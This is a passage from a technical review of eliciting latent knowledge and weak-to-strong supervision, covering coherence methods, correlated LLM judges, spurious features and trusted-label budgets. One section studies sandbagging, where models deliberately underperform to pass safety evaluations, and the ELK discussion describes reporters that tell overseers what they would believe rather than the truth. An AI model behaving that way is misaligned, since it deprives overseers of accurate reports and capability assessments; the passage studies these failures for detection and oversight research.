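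When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, performance from training on true labels improved by about 10 points. The baselines mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it already knows. Coherence can't provide that new information, although they did not test ICM on the larger sets.

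### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when no one provides labels, the information in the final labels comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. ICM's score differs slightly because the model predicts each label from all the others, whereas for coherence it predicts each answer only from those before it.

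The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set formed by choosing the most likely answer to each question separately. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest choose mustard or something else for burgers, and ketchup or something else for fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, so it is the most coherent answer.

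One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that a false set of answers usually conflicts with much of what the model learned in pretraining, which makes it improbable and therefore less coherent. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply is convincing for unusual errors but weaker for common ones. They prove that the best prior for a worst-case guarantee is the one closest to the distribution that generated the correct answers. A pretrained model approximates the distribution of what people write, which is a good substitute only where people are usually right.

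Pushing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly answer 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in the best round of each run, usually about halfway through, averaged 45.9%. Part of that peak is luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but choosing when to stop requires a way to measure accuracy.

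Reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answer behaves similarly. In the version *SpeCal* (2026) describes, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This training reinforces the right answer if 40% of the model's answers are right and no wrong answer exceeds 25%, but it reinforces a wrong answer if that answer makes up 40% and the right one only 25%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports early gains followed by collapse, and finds that the training mainly sharpens preferences the model started with.

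Using ICM on opinions gives the clearest evidence that coherence isn't specific to truth. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it to infer how Democrats, Republicans, independents and the people of various countries would answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, a Llama model predicted the answers of American political groups with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples were real survey answers. Each group has its own coherent set of answers, and where two groups contradict each other, they can't both be right. ICM found whichever concept the prompt named, such as what Republicans believe or what Democrats believe.

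Mahbub and colleagues also separated coherence from accuracy by randomly changing ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate. Prediction accuracy then fell by about 8 points on both opinion surveys. ICM's developers found the same on their own tasks. A coherent set of labels apparently shows the model which pattern to follow, and scattered errors obscure that pattern. Coherence would therefore do harm if the pattern were not the intended one. ICM also needs a model that has already learned the pattern. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and lowered accuracy for Brazil.

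### Agreement between sources and agreement within one model

Label models and coherence methods both treat agreement as evidence. A label model compares several sources' votes on the same review, while coherence methods such as CCS and ICM compare one model's judgements of different statements.

| Method | What has to agree | What must hold for agreement to indicate the intended concept |
|---|---|---|
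| Label model | Separate functions' votes on the same example | The functions make independent errors, or their dependencies are known, and they beat chance |
| CCS | The scores of a claim and its negation | A linear probe can read truth from the activations, and truth is the most salient feature that differs between the two claims |
| ICM | Each label and the model's prediction from the other labels | The model knows the concept named in the prompt, and that concept gives the most predictable consistent labels |
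| Bootstrapping | New labels and the model's earlier labels | The first answers are right often enough to indicate the concept |

Independent sources rarely make the same mistake. The three film-review functions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% are all wrong together on only 0.6% of reviews, so their agreement is strong evidence. Agreement among a single model's judgements is weaker evidence because they aren't independent. If the model takes one sarcastic review literally, it will probably take others literally too, and these mistakes become part of the pattern that makes its labels predictable.

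Suppose the literal wording of 100 reviews gives the right label for 70 of them. The model assigns 95% probability to each literal label given the others, but only 85% to each true label given the others, because sarcasm is harder for it to follow. Mutual predictability is then 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1 for the literal labels and 100 × ln 0.85 = −16.3 for the true ones. ICM therefore scores the literal labels higher, and with 200 reviews the gap would double. More data also failed to help the label model that treated a labeling function and its copy as two accurate sources.

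Logical rules don't catch this error either. A model that reads sarcasm literally will label a sarcastic review as positive and reject the claim that it is negative, so its answers are consistent. Rules help only where a mistake leads to a contradiction, such as when two solutions to the same problem reach different answers.

A separate source that understands sarcasm could reveal the mistake. This is one reason to combine coherence with weak labels, as one of the AI agents' methods did by giving more weight to weak labels that agreed with CCS. With only one model, a user has to assume that the intended concept is the most salient one that fits the prompt. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that standard test datasets often satisfy this assumption. They found that several such methods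 pick up the wrong feature when it doesn't hold, as the next section describes.

The assumption matters in the diamond-in-the-vault example because "Is the diamond safe?" and "Would a viewer believe the diamond is safe?" each have a coherent set of answers. A coherence method would return whichever set the predictor represents more prominently.

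## When does the model learn its supervisors' mistakes instead of the truth?

A model learns its supervisors' mistakes when those mistakes follow a pattern that the model can represent and that fits the labels better than the truth does. Models trained on film reviews labelled by keyword rules often avoid this, because the rules' mistakes appear scattered when the model is given the whole review. Human mistakes may be easier to learn, because they depend on what people can see and already believe, and pretraining on human writing gives a model extensive training in predicting both.

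### A model that predicts what people believe

Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter in their story of the diamond in the vault. A direct translator answers from the predictor's own representation of what happened, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people understand the situation, so both fit the labels equally well.

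If people also mislabel some situations, training favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and get 100 of them wrong because they can't tell that someone has tampered with the camera. Each reporter gives 99% probability to its answer. The human simulator matches every label, so its total loss is 10,000 × −ln 0.99, or about 101. The direct translator contradicts 100 of the labels and loses −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, on each, so its total loss is about 560. Doubling the data doubles the difference. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because it can also predict people's beliefs more accurately.

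With perfect labels, the two reporters fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on which one training finds more easily. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. Some proposals reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict, since a human simulator needs only the predicted video and can ignore the rest of that state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that works out which situations a person would consider possible given the video, then picks one using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers vary with the internal state but are no more truthful. This variant is also much simpler and faster than the direct translator whenever the human simulator is.

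### The condition that a human simulator breaks

Lang and colleagues' expansion theory explains both how a student can correct errors in its labels and why a human simulator doesn't. With enough expansion, a robust student that is right on the correctly labelled examples must also be right on some of the mislabelled ones. A human simulator is wrong on all of the mislabelled ones, so either it isn't robust or there isn't enough expansion.

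The definition of a neighbour determines which condition fails. Suppose a second, untampered camera films the same theft, and people label its video correctly. If the two videos count as neighbours, the mislabelled video has a correctly labelled neighbour. But the human simulator isn't robust, because it answers "safe" for the first video and "stolen" for the second. A developer who knew that both videos showed the same event could penalize this inconsistency.

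Now suppose the neighbours are rewordings of the question, or slightly different plans that hide the theft equally well. People are wrong about all of them, so there is no expansion, even though the human simulator can be perfectly robust. The film-review experiment had expansion because the rule's mistakes depended on a single word, which a paraphrase could replace. Paraphrasing a question about the vault doesn't correct people's mistake about what happened there.

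Other theories of weak-to-strong generalization have similar limits. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a 2024 framework as covering cases where the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes, but a human simulator can fit them by definition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) explains that the misfit results tie the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor, so they guarantee no gain for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly. These theories give sufficient conditions for improvement, and a student that doesn't meet them might still improve, so experiments are needed to find out how often real models copy mistakes.

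### Supervisors with the same blind spots

Several supervisors would help if they made different mistakes, since some could then label correctly what others get wrong. Developers already use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people as correct for each of 1,000 sentence pairs.

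The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine judges' average error rate is as noisy as that of about two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

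All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap. Two better label models, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting, closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset, even with access to the correct answers.

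Some of these shared errors may be differences in interpretation, because people often disagreed about the pairs. On pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the errors were incorrect answers of "contradiction", so the models may apply that word more broadly than people do. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Newer and more accurate models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses:

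| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing frontier models from different companies made little difference. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, so adding the small models doubled the equivalent number of independent judges. The panel of eleven still wasn't the most accurate, because the small models were wrong so often.

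Wrong reference answers could explain part of the high correlation among the best judges. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge makes independent errors on 5% of the examples. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33, because judges who answered correctly would all be marked wrong on the examples with wrong reference answers. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for how difficult each example was for the small models barely changed the correlation, but that adjustment can't rule out this explanation.

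Still, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate models overlapped more in their mistakes. The comparison adjusted for agreement expected by chance, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

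Shared mistakes also limit what a student can gain from a weak supervisor. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong study. A student gained less when its mistakes resembled its supervisor's before training. The correlation between this similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy.

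Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right. The weakly supervised student answered 72% of these correctly and repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%. On questions where the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42% of the time. They take this as evidence that the supervisor passed on some knowledge of its own, though some of these correct answers may be on borderline questions where another training run would have produced a different answer.

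### Coincidences in the training data

A supervisor can also learn a coincidental pattern from its own training data and pass it on to the model. If most of the horror films in a dataset have bad reviews, a supervisor trained on it may treat any mention of ghosts as a sign of a bad review. It may then mislabel favourable reviews of horror films, which are a minority group where the pattern gives the wrong label.

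In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2026) compare the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data with its share of the examples that the supervisor labels for the student. In their theory, if the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor, given enough of these labels. Otherwise, the gain shrinks as the square of the difference between the shares grows, and may disappear. If the minority group makes up 10% of the supervisor's data, the squared difference is 0.01 when the group makes up 20% of the student's data and 0.16 when it makes up 50%.

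Elicitation could easily involve this kind of mismatch, because a supervisor learns from ordinary cases and developers most want help with unusual ones. A student also learns less of the coincidence if it represents the relevant features differently from its supervisor. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that dissimilar student-supervisor pairs gain more.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student on the weak labels as usual, then retrain it on the examples it is most confident about. This doesn't require anyone to identify the minority group, and it consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training in their experiments. It should help when the student is less confident about the examples it gets wrong. It would not correct a human simulator, which can be just as confident as the people whose beliefs it predicts.

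### When truth is not the most prominent feature

An unsupervised method can also learn something other than the truth, such as a belief that the prompt mentions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this most clearly with film reviews. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Unsupervised probes' accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%. Two simple clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs.

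Next, they added an opinion to the prompt. They described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, and randomly chose whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained on true labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations still contained it, but it was no longer the most prominent feature.

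The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" appeared twice. Another of their experiments makes this explanation less likely. They prompted the model to name the topic of a short text, after showing it examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include Alice's answer for the new text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but they stayed accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate on companies too, so the effect depends on the method.

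Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in methods that replace CCS. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency rules could exclude "Banana" and "Shed" without excluding the beliefs. Language models can represent a great many features, so Farquhar and colleagues doubt the reply that a model has only a few such features and that people could examine each one to find the model's knowledge.

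Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on the Llama 3.1 models, including bootstrapping and easy-to-hard training, which uses easy questions with known answers and then applies the result to harder ones. The main task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Adding punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement did more harm because it was more salient to the model.

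Methods could still match the wrong labels when the prompt clearly asked for the right ones. One dataset contains political statements with two uncorrelated sets of labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method followed the prompt when it asked for political leaning, but when it asked for factual accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better. On comments from a news site, most methods matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the sexual explicitness labels, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

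Canavan and colleagues hoped that an ensemble of probes would help, since some of them might track the truth. They combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on easy questions. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that favoured factual accuracy over political leaning when that was the goal. The same approach failed on the news comments. Training a probe on both CCS's loss and easy labelled questions didn't work reliably either.

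### Lopsided data and questions without a factual answer

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims, but a developer looking for rare failures may have almost no examples of them. CCS can fail in this setting because it subtracts the average activation for each final word. If every solution in the training set is correct, every text ending in "true" is a true claim and every text ending in "false" is a false one. Subtracting the averages then removes the difference between true and false claims along with the difference between the words.

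As this predicts, CCS did much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct solutions. By the same argument, training it only on wrong solutions should also have hurt, but CCS then did as well as with balanced data or better. The researchers found this surprising, and the explanation must be incomplete.

In a more realistic test, methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, an easy-to-hard probe on the larger Llama model scored 0.87, and no other method scored above 0.75. The lopsided data couldn't affect this probe because it was trained only to recognize true statements about which of two numbers is larger. But the same kind of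 probe scored only 0.67 on the smaller Llama model.

A good method should also be unsure when a question has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims and measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean roughly equal confidence on both kinds of question. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some separated right solutions from wrong ones well. A shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping, for example, ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

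These tests cover probes and prompts, used without step-by-step reasoning. They don't cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and their mix of mathematics and politics is artificial. Even so, they show how a method could score well on standard benchmarks and then fail unnoticed on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Finding the truth in models trained to answer falsely

The "quirky" models described in the first section provide more hopeful evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* covers 96 of them, made by fine-tuning eight base models on 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make mistakes when it named Bob. Bob's mistakes resemble those of a labelling function. For example, Bob labels a review "positive" whenever it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

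The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. For Alice, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to report either. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. The probes mostly learned the truth, though some in later layers followed the model's output instead.

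The best method had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The researchers chose the layer using only Alice's questions, taking the earliest one that did nearly as well as the best.

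The labels on the easy questions were important. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which an unsupervised method should be able to do. An anomaly detector that learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions flagged Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a warning would be useful even when no method can recover the right answer.

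These models are a favourable case because their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to Alice's hard questions. This encouraged a usable representation of the truth on questions as hard as those in the test. When people can't answer the questions, no trustworthy Alice can provide correct answers for fine-tuning. The vault's predictor might still represent the truth because predicting the video requires it, but nothing guarantees that a simple probe can find that representation.

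It is harder to confirm that a method has found latent knowledge when nobody deliberately introduced the false answers. *MechELK* (2026) reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. The method looks for internal features that carry the relevant information, then intervenes on them to check that they are not just spurious correlations, so the reliability of the 78.3% figure depends on that check.

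Easy-to-hard training therefore works in some cases, and it avoids training on labels that people are likely to get wrong. However, it can't rule out a human simulator, which also answers the easy questions correctly. Probes on the middle layers of the quirky models tended to track the truth, but on the political statements, even the easy-to-hard probe tracked political leaning. In both cases, the experimenters needed true answers to the hard questions to tell which feature the probe had learned.

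### Models that underperform on purpose

The models in these tests gave wrong answers because of their training or their prompts. A future model might also hide what it can do, for example to pass a safety evaluation. Researchers call this sandbagging and study it with password-locked models, which perform poorly on some tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets researchers confirm that the model still has the ability.

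In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore such abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Lower-quality demonstrations helped less. Reinforcement learning, which requires someone to judge the model's answers, also worked in many cases but was less reliable.

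In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by having one team build five models and another work out which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The second team classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two once it could train them. Restoring the hidden ability was easier, since training on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task returned every sandbagging model to full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

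Demonstrations from tasks on which the models already performed normally did not restore performance on the others, probably because they gave the models nothing to correct. This is a problem for easy-to-hard training, because a model could answer every checkable question properly and underperform only on the rest. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own.

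These recent results concern correct demonstrations, and weak labels should be less effective against sandbagging. If a model limits itself to its supervisor's level and makes the same mistakes, it already fits the weak labels, so training on them doesn't push it to do better. A weak label that is more accurate than the model's answer would push it to improve, but only up to the supervisor's level. Correct answers to questions the supervisor gets wrong push it to go further, because the model can't match them while still imitating the supervisor.

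## How many trusted labels are needed, and what can only they settle?

Several possible truths can fit the same unlabelled data equally well, and identifying the right one then requires trusted labels or an assumption that serves the same purpose. In theory, the number of labels needed to choose between weak supervisors grows with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student. Measuring a model's accuracy can take many more labels, and using a judge that is no more accurate than the model can at best halve that number.

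### An inaccurate supervisor can be the better teacher

A student doesn't inherit all of a weak supervisor's mistakes, as Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem implied for a single supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, when a developer has several supervisors, giving the more accurate ones more weight in training can therefore fail. The value of each supervisor depends on the error that remains after the student's learning rule has filtered it.

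Suppose two supervisors rate films. The first one's mistakes depend on whether a review has an odd number of words, and its average squared error is 8. The second one's mistakes depend on the review's length, and its error is 2. The student can't represent everything that determines the true ratings, so it would have an error of 2 even if it trained on true labels. Any mistakes it copies add to that. With Li and Cai's numbers, the results are:

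| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Error of a student that represents length but not odd word counts | Error of a student that represents odd word counts but not length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both cases, but the students' average is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For a student that represents only length, the first supervisor is the better teacher even though it is less accurate, because the student filters out all of its mistakes. The supervisors' combined rating is most accurate with 20% of the weight on the first and 80% on the second. A student trained on that mixture would have an error of 3.28, compared with 2 if trained on the first supervisor alone.

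Li and Cai prove that even a complete table of how the supervisors' errors overlap usually leaves open whether the student will copy all of the combined error, none of it, or any amount in between. The most accurate mixture is also the best one to learn from only if the student reliably copies every mistake, as a student that fits its labels perfectly does.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

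To choose the best weights, a developer needs to know something about the truth. Li and Cai show with a small example that unlabelled data may not provide it. In film-review terms, each review has three unrelated features, and each feature is +1 for half of the reviews and −1 for the other half. Call them u, z and v. The student can represent u and z but not v. Measured from the average rating, the two supervisors' ratings are

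- supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

In one world the true rating is ½u + v, and in the other it is −½u − v. Supervisor 1's error in the first world is (2u + z + v) − (½u + v) = 1.5u + z, so its average squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Its student loses v and predicts 2u + z, which is off by 1.5u + z − v, for an error of 4.25. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table:

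| | True rating ½u + v | True rating −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |

The best weighting mixes the two supervisors' ratings. If supervisor 1's ratings get weight t and supervisor 2's get 1 − t, the student predicts (4t − 2)u + z. In the first world, the right coefficient on u is ½, so t = 5/8. In the second, it is −½, so t = 3/8.

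A developer without trusted labels sees the same reviews, ratings and student predictions in both worlds. Using one world's best weights in the other raises the student's error from 2 to 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both, and Li and Cai prove that no procedure can guarantee a lower expected error in both worlds, however many unlabelled reviews it uses or students it trains. The developer also can't tell whether training a student on supervisor 1 is worthwhile, because training raises the error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second.

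The table also shows why a developer shouldn't choose a supervisor just by how much its student improves on it. In the first world, supervisor 2's student improves the most, from 11.25 to 8.25, but is still much worse than supervisor 1's student.

The two possible truths here are exact opposites, so the example resembles the sign ambiguity in label models, and a single error-free rating would show which world is real. In Li and Cai's second, less obvious example, two supervisors learn correctly from the true ratings, but each can use only one feature, and both have an error of 5 in both worlds. The first supervisor's student has an error of about 4.8 in one world and 7.5 in the other, while the second supervisor's student has the same two errors in the opposite worlds. So a developer could know each supervisor's error exactly and still not know which supervisor to use.

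*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in another theoretical framework. A pretrained model trained on weak labels keeps some error no matter how much data there is, because the pretraining data and the weak labels are both biased, and mixing them generally doesn't cancel their biases.

### What a label model can recover

Li and Cai also work out which assumption about the supervisors' errors would let a label model help here. Each supervisor's rating must be some multiple a of the true rating plus an error, and that error must be unrelated to the predictions of the *other* supervisors' students. Then, for supervisor j and the student of another supervisor k,

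average of (j's rating × k's student's prediction) = aⱼ × average of (true rating × k's student's prediction)

We can compute the left side without labels. If it is 6 for supervisor 1 paired with supervisor 3's student, and 3 for supervisor 2 paired with the same student, then a₁ is twice a₂. As in the triplet method, three supervisors are enough to make all such comparisons.

One number remains unknown, because doubling every true rating and halving every a would leave all the averages unchanged, as would reversing the signs of both. In the triplet method, the true label was always +1 or −1, so only its sign was unknown. Here its size is unknown too, and the best weights depend on it. A few trusted labels can supply the missing number, and how many are needed doesn't rise with the number of supervisors. Even then, the developer doesn't know whether the student will be more accurate than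 the ratings it learns from.

The assumption can fail even when errors are independent. If a student can represent only a blend of the truth and one supervisor's error, that error will appear in its predictions even when it trains on true labels. Unlabelled data can't show whether the assumption holds.

### The cost of choosing between supervisors

Without such an assumption, the cost depends on how many differences between the students' predictions are still unresolved. Li and Cai's learning rule is linear, so training a student on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing the predictions of students trained separately. The trusted labels therefore only have to set the weights on a few finished students. With n trusted labels,

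expected extra error ≤ v × d / n

where v is an upper limit on the average squared size of a trusted label, and d is the number of unresolved differences. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1. It can be smaller, and needn't be a whole number, if the developer knows exactly how the supervisors were trained. No method can do better than this in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

In the example with two worlds, d is 1 and the largest squared rating is 1.5² = 2.25. Ninety trusted labels limit the expected extra error to 0.025, a tenth of what equal weights give, even if the developer doesn't know that only two truths are possible. With five supervisors, the developer would need at most four times as many labels for the same v and extra error.

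The size of the student's representation doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters a lot when training on trusted labels alone. Suppose the truth depends on about 500 features of the representation, and the noise in the trusted labels has a variance of 1. In Li and Cai's simplified statistical model, any method that uses only 100 trusted labels has an expected error of at least about 500/100 = 5. If the best mixture of five supervisors has an error of 0.5, using the 100 labels to choose the mixture's weights gives an error of about 0.56. The supervisors' advantage disappears at around 1,000 trusted labels, where the bound for trusted labels alone falls to 500/1,000 = 0.5, because more labels can't reduce the mixture's error below 0.5. This resembles the crossover points that Zhang, Cai and colleagues measured for keyword rules.

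These results cover squared error and students that share one linear learning rule, such as a linear layer on a frozen representation. They don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model or adjusting the training settings for each mixture of labels, because neither is linear. All the experiments use synthetic data. They match the theory closely, with the extra error roughly doubling as d goes from 2 to 4 and again from 4 to 8. In one simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like the structured case.

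Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If someone tampers with the camera in one plan out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 plans has a 37% chance of containing no tampering. The formula still holds, but rare cases with very large errors make v large, so the guarantee is of little use.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers can also train the student on trusted labels directly. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how best to divide a fixed budget between weak labels and good ones. They priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, in imaginary money. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the weak labels, and the student, with 8 billion, trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The averages for three common-sense reasoning tasks were:

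| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels, in the best mix | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% |

Small budgets buy too few good labels to train on, so weak labels are the better buy. Once the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, good labels are worth more. With $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, which split the money about evenly. With $1,025, weak labels made up 30% of the best mix but only about 4% of its cost. On a set of five tasks, Mallen and Belrose found that weak labels alone were best up to $64, a mixture from $256 to $512, and good labels alone from $1,024. Unlike many weak-supervision benchmarks, the study counted validation labels as part of the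 budget.

Putting two examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were good or weak. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt makes the task more salient to the model. Choosing which examples to label also helped a little. With a $257 budget, buying good labels for the student model's least confident predictions raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

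Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably elicit the latent knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter student, but 256 elicited most of it in a 70-billion-parameter model. Ten good labels were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92%, so weak labels could add almost nothing. OpenAI's additional training of that model may have made the knowledge MMLU tests unusually easy to elicit.

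The label prices in this study are assumed, and they exclude the cost of the 8,000 true labels used to train the weak supervisor. The tasks all have two possible answers, and their labels are not reliable enough to test whether a student can exceed 99% accuracy, a level that a safety check might need. If nobody can answer a question, no budget can buy a good label for it, so a developer has only weak labels to use.

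### Measuring accuracy with a flawed judge

Someone also has to measure the finished student's accuracy. A language model can judge the student's answers cheaply, and prediction-powered inference uses some true labels to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge marks 80% of the student's 10,000 answers as right. On 100 answers with true labels, it marks 78 as right, but 85 actually are. The judge underestimates accuracy by 7 points on these, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 87%.

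This correction removes the bias on average, but its precision still depends on the number of true labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, even with unlimited verdicts from a judge, n true labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) true labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels.

If the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge assesses 90% of those answers correctly, the judge saves only a small share of the true labels. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. ρ² is about 0.39 in this case, so a measurement that needs 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs about 610 with it.

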